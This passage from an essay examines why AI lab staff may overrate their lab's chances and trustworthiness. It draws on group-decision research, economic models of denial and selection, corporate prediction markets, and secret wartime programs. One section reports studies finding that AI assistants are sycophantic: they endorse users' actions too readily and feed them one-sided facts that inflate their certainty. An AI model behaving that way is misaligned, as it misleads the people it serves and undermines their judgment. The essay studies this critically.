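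Stasser and Titus gave some groups information that split their members between B and C, hoping that the disagreement would bring out the facts about A. These groups were no more likely to choose A. Similarly, two factions in a lab could argue over how to win a race against a rival while neither mentions the evidence in favor of an agreement with that rival.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found the same pattern across 65 studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarizes the meta-analysis as finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the decisive facts were scattered among members than when everyone had them all. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that groups spent more time discussing facts everyone knew, but that only the amount of discussion of facts that not everyone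 knew affected the quality of their decisions.

Secrecy should make this worse in an AI program. If a lab keeps security findings, safety results and news of rivals in separate teams, more of the important facts will be known to only a few people in a meeting. *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, found that close ties can help in this situation, although Janis would have expected them to add to the problem. In a task about identifying a criminal suspect, groups whose members knew each other did better when each person had unique clues, because they pooled what they knew, while groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that appointing a devil's advocate also improved decisions, though it caused more personal conflict.

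### Forecasting teams that beat individuals

The best evidence for discussion comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, began in 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project. Volunteers gave probabilities for 199 political and economic events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to teams of up to 25 that discussed the questions on a website.

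They scored every forecast with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50 percent to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. These are the average scores of forecasters who had no training in probability:

| When they made the forecast | Year 1, alone | Year 1, in a team | Year 2, alone | Year 2, in a team |
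| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First week of the question | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Last week | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Teams improved both calibration and resolution, the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't. Heath and Gonzalez had found that conversation improved neither. Just seeing other people's forecasts helped less than belonging to a team, so the discussion itself seems to have helped. Members who commented more also tended to be more accurate.

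Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, used data on 982 people from the same project to look for groupthink. Teams again beat individuals. More cooperative teams did better, as did teams whose members reasoned explicitly about probabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that getting along is itself a danger.

However, the researchers had taught these teams to keep high standards of evidence and to criticize one another constructively, so some of their advantage may have come from this training. The forecasters could also see their own and their team's scores on leader boards. They had no power over the events they predicted and nothing to lose by changing their minds, whereas a lab's leaders may have promised investors that the lab will win.

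Even a very short discussion can improve accuracy. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment at a live event where groups of five talked for about a minute before agreeing on an estimate. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of 1,400 individual ones. Because the four groups talked separately, one group's mistake could not spread to the rest, as it could in a large staff meeting.

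### What separates the good discussions from the bad

The tasks differ too much for any one condition to explain all of these results, but three seem to matter.

Feedback probably matters most. Over many months, the forecasting teams repeatedly learned how accurate their forecasts had been, while most of the groups that became overconfident made only one decision. Scoring also matters, because a forecaster who feels 60 percent sure but says 90 can expect a worse Brier score than if they had said 60.

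Independent first estimates help by preserving disagreements that discussion might erase. They do not fully solve the problem, as Messervey's private predictions showed. They also show whether the most confident members are the most likely to be right. *Wise teamwork* (2021), a study of 969 face-to-face discussions, found that groups whose confidence poorly matched their accuracy benefited less from talking.

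A lab could meet all three conditions when it forecasts the pace of AI. New models and benchmark results appear every few months, and staff could write down probabilities before they discuss them. The conditions would be harder to meet when a lab forecasts its own rank among rivals. Staff get some feedback when a rival releases a model, but they can't see what the rival has kept back, and they may disagree about what counts as leading. They could still score narrower forecasts, such as whether a rival will pass a certain test before they do.

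Staff at a lab get almost no feedback or scoring on their judgments of its trustworthiness. They never find out what would have happened if a rival had led, so their confidence that their own lab is the safest can't be scored. They could in principle make independent estimates, but at a lab that hires for commitment to its mission, as Anthropic does, those estimates would probably be similar before any discussion began. The experiments therefore give the most reason to distrust a lab's confidence in its own trustworthiness.

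### Flattering AI assistants

Lab staff now also discuss their ideas with AI models, which tend to be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

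Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. A brief conversation with an agreeable chatbot made participants' opinions more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence. The increase in certainty came mainly from the one-sided facts the chatbot supplied, not from its praise, so asking an assistant to leave out the compliments would do little to reduce it.

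Neither study could show whether people had become less accurate, because personal conflicts and political opinions seldom have a correct answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths used a puzzle that has one. They had 557 people try to work out a hidden rule for sequences of three numbers with help from an AI. An ordinary chatbot held back discovery and raised confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. When participants instead saw random examples of the true rule, they discovered it five times as often. The chatbot could mislead people without saying anything false, just by offering examples that fit the guess they already had.

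AI researchers know about sycophancy and may be better than the public at discounting it. But a lab's employees mostly use their own company's models, so if ten of them each check a plan with an assistant, they may all get much the same opinion and mistake it for independent support. An assistant that argues back could help, since Rathje and colleagues found that disagreeable chatbots made people less certain. Their participants preferred the agreeable ones, though, and thought the disagreeable ones were biased.

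## How an organization can share an inflated belief without silencing anyone

Colleagues and chatbots can inflate a belief by talking about it, but an organization can also become too confident without any persuasion. Economists have described two ways this could happen. People may ignore bad news because their colleagues do, or the organization may attract people who already overrate it. Neither requires a domineering leader, and in both cases everyone may be saying what they think.

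### Denial that spreads

The Princeton economist Roland Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink: Collective Delusions in Organizations and Markets*, built a mathematical model of motivated denial. The members of a group share a project that may turn out well or badly, and each decides whether to put effort into it. Each member eventually receives

θ[αe_i + (1 − α)e_−i]

where:

- θ is the value of the project, which is θH after good news and θL after bad news;
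- e_i is the member's own effort, either 1 or 0;
- e_−i is the average effort of everyone else;
- α is the weight of the member's own effort in the result, and 1 − α is the weight of everyone else's.

Effort reduces a member's payoff by c. Members also feel hope or dread before the results arrive, and the weight s measures how much those feelings matter to them. If s is 0.3, looking forward to a gain of 10 is worth as much as receiving 3.

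At the start, all members see the same news, which is good with probability q. If it is bad, a member can face it and stop working, or put it out of mind and carry on. Members who habitually put bad news out of mind know this about themselves, so they don't become certain that all is well. They return to their initial belief that the news is good with probability q.

A member's response to bad news depends on whether colleagues' denial helps or harms. If θL is positive, as it might be for a sports team having a poor season, colleagues who ignore the news and keep trying still do some good, which makes the news easier to accept. If θL is negative, colleagues who carry on add to everyone's losses. A member who accepts the news must then dread the harm they are doing as well as the state of the project, and so has more reason to deny it. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion."

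To put numbers on this, let q = 0.8, θH = 10, θL = −8, c = 1, α = 0.3 and s = 0.3. Suppose also that members care about the future as much as the present, and that ignoring bad news costs them practically nothing. If the news is bad, one member's total payoff, including feelings, is:

| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues ignore it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member faces the news | 0 | −7.28 |
| Member ignores it | −0.40 | −7.08 |

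When colleagues accept the bad news, they stop work, and a member who also stops ends up with a total of 0. A member who ignores the news gains 3 from hope but loses 1 to the effort of working and 2.4 when the project fails, for a total of −0.4.

When colleagues ignore the news, their efforts cost the member 5.6 whatever he does. Facing this adds dread worth 1.68, for a total of −7.28. If he ignores the news too, he pays 1 for his effort and loses the full 8. But he expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 6.4, and that hope is worth 1.92 to him, so his total is −7.08. (His hope is weaker than in the first case because a habitual denier can't fully trust a cheerful memory.)

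Each member therefore does best by copying the others. Two groups of identical people could receive the same news, and one could settle into accepting it while the other settles into denying it. Nobody in either group would gain by changing alone, even though the members of the group in denial are much worse off.

Both habits can be stable, for some values of s, if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

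The left side, 3.6, is the hope habitual deniers miss out on because they know their own habit. The right side, 5.6, is the loss a member suffers from colleagues' denial. The left side is smaller, so the condition holds. Collective denial is stable once s passes 0.28, and collective realism is stable until s reaches 0.34. Someone working alone, with α = 1, would stay realistic until s reached 0.9.

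In this example, that difference comes mainly from shared responsibility rather than contagion. A lone worker who ignores bad news bears the whole loss of 8, while a group member bears only 2.4 of the loss from their own effort. That lowers the limit of realism from 0.9 to 0.34 even if all the member's colleagues are realists. Being surrounded by deniers lowers it further, to 0.22.

### Where the model fits an AI lab

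Janis thought of cohesion as close bonds between members, but in Bénabou's model it is a shared fate, which even colleagues who dislike each other can have. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in its stock, and most never moved the money out. Bénabou expects collective denial to be most common in ventures with new and complex technology, a good chance of profit and a small chance of disaster, especially if members cannot easily leave. He also thinks the optimism that helps a young company get started can become dangerous once the stakes are high.

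Frontier labs fit most of this description. Their researchers can usually find another job, which should make denial less tempting. But quitting does not protect anyone from a global catastrophe, so staff have as much reason to deny that risk as if they could not leave. The public can't escape a catastrophe either, so the model gives no reason to expect lab staff to be more complacent about it than other people, and some staff at Anthropic are openly frightened of it. The model is more useful for news that threatens employees in particular, such as evidence that their lab is falling behind or doing harm by taking part in the race.

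Under this model, high confidence at a lab is a weaker sign of denial than confidence that stays the same after a disappointing training run or a safety incident. In the example, members of a group in denial think the project has an 80 percent chance of being good whether the news was good or bad. Their belief is correct on average, but they don't react to the news. If people are unaware of their own habit of denial, they will also be overconfident on average.

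A larger potential loss can stop a group from denying bad news. If the loss in the example were 20 instead of 8, collective denial would require s to be above 0.39, so this group would be realistic. Bénabou finds that under some conditions, worse news can instead push a realistic group into denial.

He extends the argument to people who avoid finding out. If a colleague's ignorance leads them to take risks that fall on you, you may prefer not to know either. A lab whose teams all put off an awkward safety test could be in this position, with no bad result for anyone to suppress.

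The psychological assumption has some experimental support. Bénabou describes two studies in which people received several rounds of accurate information about how they ranked on an IQ test. They adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and more accurately after good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact score. When the ranking was random, and so revealed nothing about them, the bias disappeared. But these studies tested individuals, and Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of denial across a whole firm.

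### Why beliefs follow the leader

A chief executive's mistakes can cost employees their jobs, while one employee's mistakes barely affect the chief executive. Denial therefore spreads mostly downwards.

Suppose that the 70 percent of an employee's result that depended on colleagues now depends entirely on the chief executive, whose own result depends only on her decisions. With the same numbers as before, she behaves like someone working alone. She faces bad news if her s is below 0.9 and ignores it completely if her s is above about 1.41. An employee with an s of 0.3 copies her in both cases. If she is realistic, he has little to dread, so he is realistic too. If she isn't, she is leading the company into a loss he cannot prevent, so he prefers to believe in her plan.

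A leader's inflated belief can spread to employees even if she doesn't promote it or punish anyone. Janis's favored remedy, having the leader hold back her opinion during meetings, would do little good if employees could tell from the company's actions what she believed. Making her face bad news would help more, since the employees would then face it too.

### Why members protect dissent and then refuse to hear it

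Before any news arrives, the members of the original group would agree to protect dissenters. Collective denial leaves each of them 7.08 worse off when the news is bad. It leaves them 1.08 worse off even when the news is good, because they can't fully enjoy it if they know they would have believed the same thing anyway. With a 20% chance of bad news, the average loss is 0.2 × 7.08 + 0.8 × 1.08, or about 2.28. Protection for whistle-blowers, an official devil's advocate or a free press can prevent that loss by making bad news hard to suppress, since people have less reason to ignore a warning they expect to hear again.

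Members' interests change once they have ignored the bad news and done the work. If a colleague then proves that the project is bad, the proof replaces hope worth 1.92 with dread worth 2.4, and comes too late to save anything. Members would rather not listen, and may try to silence the colleague. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed.

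If the warning comes while there is still time to stop, the group in the example would gain by heeding it. But everyone would have to change course together, and members may suspect the dissenter's motives. If s is above 1.41, members would prefer not to know even when they could still stop.

Janis believed that pressure on dissenters helps to produce agreement. In Bénabou's model, people already share the belief and pressure dissenters to protect it. An observer who sees colleagues pressure a critic therefore can't tell whether the pressure created the belief. The model also implies that a safeguard does little good if the group can remove it after bad news arrives. This is a reason to worry about labs whose leaders can rewrite their own safety commitments.

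### Selection by optimism

An organization can be overconfident even if none of its members ignores any of the news. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) shows how this can happen. People disagree at the start about which action is most likely to succeed, and each chooses the one that looks best to them. They are more likely to choose an action whose chances they have overestimated than one whose chances they have underestimated, so they tend to be too optimistic about their choice and to expect to outperform others.

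The effect can be large. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives figures for someone choosing between equally good options, using estimates that are right on average. With three options, the best-looking one will seem better than it is by about 0.85 times the typical error (the standard deviation). With 30 options, it will seem better by about twice the typical error. Suppose a researcher has offers from three labs that each have a 30 percent chance of leading, and her estimates are typically off by 15 points. On average, she will give the lab she picks a 43 percent chance.

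The winner's curse makes the most optimistic lab in a field likely to be wrong. Self-selection can have a similar effect on the staff of every lab at once. Suppose a lab's true chance of leading is 30 percent, and outsiders' estimates of it are unbiased and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Only people who put the chance above 40 percent want to work there. About a quarter of the outsiders qualify, and their average estimate is about 49 percent. At three such labs, the average staff estimates would add up to 147 percent, although the labs' true chances add up to 90 percent and nobody has changed their mind since joining.

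In the two-program race described at the start, racing was better than sharing the prize when a program's chance was above about 0.71. If each program's true chance is 0.50 and only people who put it above 0.60 join, the staff's estimates will average about 0.69. That is slightly below the threshold, so they would still choose to share the prize.

Employees could correct for this by treating the views of people who turned the job down as evidence and moving their own estimates towards the average. Van den Steen assumes that they don't, because people who start from different assumptions can know that others disagree and still think themselves right. For example, an employee who thinks outsiders don't understand AI won't adjust their estimate.

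The same bias can survive failure. Van den Steen's *Skill or Luck?* finds that people who overrate their chosen action tend to credit it when things go well and blame outside causes when they don't. Suppose a lab adopts a safety method because its researchers overrate it. They will credit the method if a model behaves well but suspect something else if the model misbehaves, because they were sure the method worked. The paper uses this mechanism to explain why each member of a group may think they are the best, and why two people's estimates of their own contributions often add up to more than 100 percent.

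In *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, Van den Steen (2010) applies similar reasoning to companies. Firms screen applicants, applicants choose firms they agree with, and managers decide what their staff work on and therefore what the staff learn. Shared beliefs can develop this way without anyone intending it, and they persist as employees come and go. These beliefs should be strongest among important employees, in older and more successful firms where employees make important decisions, and under a manager with strong views.

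Anthropic's interviews about commitment to the mission are a form of screening, and Amodei has strong views. But Van den Steen also warns against crediting a strong culture with a company's success, because the success may have produced the culture. A lab's success may therefore seem to confirm its shared beliefs when it has only made them more common.

### What Wall Street managers did with their own money

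The mortgage business before the 2008 crash offers a way to tell sincere confidence from salesmanship. American house prices rose rapidly until 2006, while banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them. If the bankers knew that a crash was coming, they had good reason to avoid losing money on their own homes.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, used public records to trace the homes of 400 mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business, most of them chosen at random from the attendance list of an industry conference in early 2006. They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate.

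The managers were no quicker than the analysts or lawyers to sell before the crash. In 2005, managers who already owned a home bought a second one or moved to a more expensive one at a rate of 0.12 purchases per person, compared with 0.07 for the analysts and 0.08 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for owning several homes, the gap with the analysts was 0.07, and the gap with the lawyers was not statistically significant. The gap with the analysts was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was worse, than around New York. The managers' housing investments did significantly worse than those of either comparison group.

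This is good evidence that the managers weren't only pretending to be confident, but it doesn't establish why they were confident. The managers also bought homes at a higher rate than both other groups in 2002, before much of a bubble had formed. That fits lasting optimism about housing, or simply a rising income, better than denial. Cheng and colleagues note that someone who reasoned perfectly from the available information might also have missed the bubble. The researchers could not see the managers' other investments, some of which may have offset the risk, and few of the managers would have been subprime borrowers, the people with poor credit whose loans caused much of the trouble.

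A similar test at an AI lab would be to check what employees do with their shares when they are free to sell. The results would be harder to interpret, since a sensible person with most of their wealth in one company should sell some of it even if they think the company will win. But employees who keep nearly all their shares are probably sincere when they say the company will win.

### Google's internal betting markets

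From 2005, Google let its employees bet on whether the company would meet its own goals. A contract might pay one unit of play money if a product launched on time, so a price of 0.70 meant that traders gave an on-time launch a 70 percent chance. Employees could use play money to buy raffle tickets for prizes totaling about $10,000 a quarter. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) compared the prices with what happened and looked at who had bet on what.

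The market's prices were too optimistic, mainly about whether projects would finish on schedule. They showed no clear optimistic bias about product quality or demand, and a pessimistic one about events outside the company. People working on a project, and their friends, were especially likely to bet on its success. They may have overrated the team or wanted to impress management, which could see the prices on the company's internal home page.

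Some of the optimism seems to have come from employees' mood. When Google's stock rose by 2 percent, contracts on good outcomes traded 3 to 4 percentage points higher, but the effect disappeared within days. If real news about the company had raised the stock, the higher contract prices should have lasted. Employees betting just to please their managers would also have had little reason to bet more optimistically when the stock rose.

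Newly hired Google employees were more optimistic than others. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they may have mistaken goals for forecasts. Google advised teams to set goals that they would meet only about 65 percent of the time. Longer-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money trading. By the end of 2007 the market's optimism had largely disappeared, because traders learned from experience and those who traded badly tended to drop out.

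At Google, then, people arrived too optimistic and seem to have become more realistic the longer they stayed. This fits selection or inexperience much better than a culture that makes people more deluded over time. There is some evidence that beliefs also spread at work. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier paper on the same markets, found that people who sat within a few feet of one another tended to make similar bets. However, neighbors often have the same information, so their bets might have matched even if neither had influenced the other.

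Doubters could also express their views through the markets. For six quarters Google had failed to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders had bet heavily that it would not succeed. One of its leaders told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company," and the audience laughed. Management changed its plans and filled the job the next quarter.

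An AI lab could run such a prediction market on launch dates and test results, but not on its own trustworthiness, because no result would settle the bet. A market on how the lab ranks against its competitors would also be difficult. Google left out projects that were too secret for the whole staff to discuss, and the same rule at an AI lab would exclude much of the evidence about who is ahead.

### Telling pressure, denial and selection apart

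A lab's staff could sound equally confident under any of the three mechanisms. To tell the mechanisms apart, a researcher would need to know what staff say privately, what they believed when they joined and what they believe after leaving.

| Evidence | Pressure to conform | Motivated denial | Selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private and public estimates | Private ones are lower | Both are high | Both are high |
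| Beliefs on accepting the job | Similar to those of qualified outsiders | Similar to those of qualified outsiders | Already high |
| Beliefs after leaving | People voice doubts they already had | Confidence falls as their stake in the lab shrinks | Little change |
| A new leader with different views | Public statements change quickly | Private beliefs change too | Beliefs change only as staff are replaced |

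The mechanisms can also work together. Suppose qualified outsiders give a lab a 30 percent chance of leading, recruits give it 45 percent on the day they accept, and established staff privately give it 50 percent but publicly say 60. Of the 30-point excess, 15 points would come from selection, 5 from something that happens inside the lab, and 10 from the difference between what staff believe and what they say.

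The 5 points gained after joining could reflect denial or knowledge, since employees see results that outsiders don't. A researcher could distinguish the two by checking whether dated forecasts become more accurate with time at the lab, and whether staff lower their estimates after bad news as readily as they raise them after good news.

Employees' public views can differ from their private ones even when leaders aren't bullying anyone. The need to attract investors and recruits gives staff a reason to exaggerate. *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?* (Li and Van den Steen, 2019) also shows in a formal model that people may enforce norms that go against their own beliefs, so that an organization's norms and its members' actual opinions diverge. In a lab where this happens, employees could be correcting one another for doubts that most of them share.

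Evidence from former employees is the easiest to get but also the easiest to misread. Zarkesh recognized the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after he left Anthropic, as we would expect if he had been in denial. But people who leave are more likely than others to have had doubts, and those who publish letters about it are even less typical. A fair test would record everyone's estimates when they join, then compare the estimates of those who leave with their own earlier ones. It would also separate those who kept their shares from those who sold, because a former employee who still owns a large stake has much the same reason to hope as before.

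## Did secrecy and insulation distort past national-security programs?

A researcher would need staff members' private estimates to learn whether they overrate their AI lab, and nobody has yet collected these. Historians of some secret government programs have better evidence, including classified forecasts, recordings of private conversations and, eventually, the facts about the rival. All the programs described here were secret, but the people inside them did not all make the same mistake.

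### Germany's uranium project

From July 1945 to January 1946, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. Most had worked on the uranium project, Germany's wartime research into nuclear fission. Their intellectual leader was the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who laughed when a colleague wondered whether the house had microphones. The British government kept the transcripts top secret for nearly fifty years, according to The New York Review of Books.

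*Bomb Apologetics*, by Bernstein and Cassidy, reports that German nuclear scientists believed they were far ahead of the Allies. According to Walker in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Heisenberg begged the British officer in charge in June 1945 to let him meet British and American scientists and tell them about the latest German theories. By then the Americans had had a working reactor for two and a half years, which Germany never achieved.

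On August 6 an officer told the German physicists at Farm Hall that the BBC had reported an atomic bomb. Otto Hahn, who co-discovered fission, had thought a bomb would take another twenty years, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. Heisenberg did not believe the report and suggested that the Americans had been listening to "some dilettante in America who knows very little about it." The scientists accepted the news only after hearing the official announcement at nine that evening.

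The German scientists' belief that they were ahead had once been fairly reasonable. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) finds that German and American reactor experiments were roughly level until the middle of 1942. The Americans then pulled ahead, but the Germans could not see this because the Americans had stopped publishing on fission in 1940. When Hahn and his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker tried to recall signs of American interest, they could think only of things they had heard in 1940. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) takes this as good evidence that they had no specific intelligence about the Allied program.

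Bad physics supported the belief too. That night Heisenberg explained to Hahn how much uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, the Americans must have used:

- A bomb has to split about 10²⁴ atoms. If each split atom releases two neutrons and each of those splits another atom, this takes about 80 rounds of doubling, because 2⁸⁰ is about 10²⁴.
- He thought a neutron travels about 6 centimeters between collisions. If it wanders at random for 80 steps, it will end up about √80 × 6, or 54, centimeters from where it began.
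- The bomb therefore needs a ball of uranium with a radius of 54 centimeters. Heisenberg said this would weigh about a ton, but Bernstein and Cassidy calculate that it would weigh 13.

The Americans had made about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium by then, enough for one bomb. Heisenberg wrongly assumed that the ball of uranium must be big enough to hold a neutron's whole 80-step walk. A chain reaction grows as long as each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission before the neutrons escape, so the ball's radius can be close to the distance between collisions. Heisenberg had once told Hahn 50 kilograms, but now admitted, "quite honestly I have never worked it out." He had never believed that anyone could produce pure uranium-235.

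He was right that Germany could not do so during the war. Popp and colleagues agree that a uranium bomb was out of its reach. But the scientists went on to assume that nobody else could build one either, so they had little reason to find out whether anyone was trying. Their mistake about how quickly a bomb could be built led them to misjudge where they stood relative to other countries.

Historians disagree about how little the Germans understood. Walker attributes much of the confusion at Farm Hall to a lack of information about the American bomb and a "desperate desire to believe that they had not been completely outdone." Popp and colleagues think the Germans never understood how a bomb works and never started a bomb program. They point out that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Britain, worked out the essential idea in a few days in 1940. On either account, the Germans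 were much more confident in their position than they had reason to be.

Janis's model of groupthink fits the German scientists badly, because they were not a close group. Rivalry and Heisenberg's prestige seem to have done more harm than any wish to agree. Horst Korsching, one of the younger men, said that cooperation on the American scale would have been impossible in Germany, where each scientist called the others' work unimportant. Walther Gerlach, who ran the project at the end, shouted at Korsching not to contradict him. Karl Wirtz later said privately that Korsching was right, and that Gerlach had worked against the rest of them. Erich Bagge complained that he had built his apparatus for separating uranium against Heisenberg's wishes.

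The scientists behaved more like Janis's groups after the news than before it. Within hours, Weizsäcker was arguing that Germany had no bomb because its physicists had not wanted one "on principle." The next day he predicted that history would credit the Germans with the peaceful reactor and the Americans and English with "this ghastly weapon of war." Some of the scientists could no longer believe they were ahead and quickly came to believe they were morally better. But the group did not silence its doubters. Hahn told Weizsäcker that he did not believe the claim about principle, and Bagge called it absurd.

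Their memories also changed to suit the occasion. On August 6 Heisenberg recalled that an official had asked him about a year earlier whether the Americans could have a uranium bomb, and that he had answered no "with complete conviction." The next day he recalled telling an SS officer in July 1944 that it was absolutely possible. Max von Laue, who had taken no part in the project, wrote to his son at the time that basically none of them had wanted to give Hitler such a weapon. In 1959 he wrote that he had heard no ethical point of view mentioned in those discussions. Historians of an AI program should be careful with its staff's accounts of what they believed before they knew how the race turned out.

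### Fear of a German bomb

The Allies made the opposite mistake, overestimating the German program. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Manhattan Project physicist Leona Marshall Libby thought "everyone was terrified" that the Germans were ahead. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, believed that until he knew otherwise for certain, he had to assume the best German scientists were working on a bomb with full support.

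In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who studies threats to human survival, compared this fear with the later American alarm over Soviet missiles. In both cases, brilliant and well-meaning people thought they were in a desperate race with a totalitarian enemy, but the enemy had decided not to race. German officials gave up on a bomb in June 1942, mainly because it would come too late for the war. Belfield thinks the American bomb effort may have brought nuclear weapons into the world ten years early.

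The ten years are a guess, but Walker also thinks that nobody would have had an atomic bomb by the summer of 1945 without the threat of Hitler getting one. It is less clear that the Allies were making a mistake when they decided to build it. Suppose that an American project would use 1 unit of resources and that a bomb only Hitler had would do 100 units of harm. The project is then worthwhile if the chance of a German bomb is above 1 percent, and nobody in 1942 could have ruled that out. But if the project also does 20 units of harm by bringing nuclear weapons forward, the chance has to be above 21 percent. Groves's rule of assuming the worst is sensible only when running an unnecessary race does little harm.

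Better information should also have changed the decision later. According to DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?*, the historian Takuma Melber thinks the Americans did not understand how badly they had overestimated the German project until Farm Hall. But Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had already learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb program to deter. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, later wrote that officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to stop him from telling his colleagues why he left.

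Secrecy kept Rotblat's reason for leaving from spreading, but it can't fully explain why the other scientists stayed. They kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945, which was publicly known. By then they had a war with Japan to finish and had already put in years of work. A project started out of fear of a rival may continue after that fear is gone.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In November a secret panel of advisers warned President Eisenhower that the United States was falling behind. By the summer of 1958, Air Force and CIA analysts expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and possibly sooner. That many missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

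Ellsberg spent that summer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalls working seventy-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise attack. He and another young analyst did not join the generous pension plan, because neither expected to live to collect it.

In September 1961, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, and Ellsberg remembers that they had actually found four. The United States had about forty ICBMs. Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, but he had chosen not to build a large force. Belfield estimates that the false alarm over Soviet missiles brought large stockpiles of ICBMs forward by about five years.

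RAND's analysts disagreed openly. When Ellsberg offered an opinion at his first session, Herman Kahn, one of the institute's best-known strategists, told him he was "absolutely wrong." Ellsberg was delighted to have found people who talked like that. But they were arguing about how to respond to a Soviet lead, and they all believed in that lead because of the same classified estimates.

Army and Navy intelligence had access to the secrets and still thought the Air Force's estimates of the missile gap were too high, but officials sidelined their dissents. The Air Force stood to gain the most from a large missile program, so self-interest may have inflated its estimates as much as isolation did.

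### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported to Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States invaded the following March and found no such weapons. In 2004 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence blamed a "group think" dynamic and cited Janis.

The committee meant that the agencies had presumed from the start that Iraq had active weapons programs and interpreted everything else accordingly. It listed four signs of groupthink: the analysts examined few alternatives, gathered information selectively, felt pressure to conform, and explained away evidence that did not fit. No agency appointed a devil's advocate or a "red team" to attack the main conclusion. Officers who ran spies had instructions to find out where the weapons were, but not whether there were any. Analysts assumed that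 sources who denied the weapons existed were lying or knew too little.

The agencies also wrote the report in under three weeks instead of the usual three to six months. They did not send it to any outside experts. A senior official told the committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus."

Some of its conclusions rested on several uncertain steps. Analysts thought a certain kind of tanker truck might be a sign of chemical weapons activity. They inferred from the trucks that Iraq was moving such weapons, and from the movements that it had resumed making them. If each of three such steps is 70 percent likely to be right given the one before, the chance that all three are right is only about 34 percent. A reader who saw only the last step would not have known how much uncertainty had built up.

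Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the Iraq intelligence failure for the government, calls the diagnosis of groupthink, taken literally, "simply incorrect" in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). Janis described tightly knit groups, but many of the people who worked on Iraq did so in relative isolation, and the groups that existed were often large and changed their members. They also disagreed sharply. For instance, the CIA believed Iraq had bought aluminum tubes to enrich uranium, while the Department of Energy thought it had bought them for another purpose.

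Jervis concedes that the committee used "groupthink" loosely, to mean general pressure to conform. Even so, he doubts that conformity explains much, because people often agree for good reasons. Iraq had used poison gas in the 1980s, hidden its programs from inspectors and kept obstructing them. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed it had weapons, and so did most of the war's critics. Nobody proposed an explanation of Saddam Hussein's behavior close to the one historians now accept. Jervis thinks better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have reversed their conclusion.

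He had consulted for the CIA and had some reason to be lenient. But the comparison with other countries is strong evidence against any explanation based on one agency's culture. It is weaker evidence that the services reached their views independently, because they shared information. For example, the main source on biological weapons, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, told his invented story to German intelligence, which passed it on.

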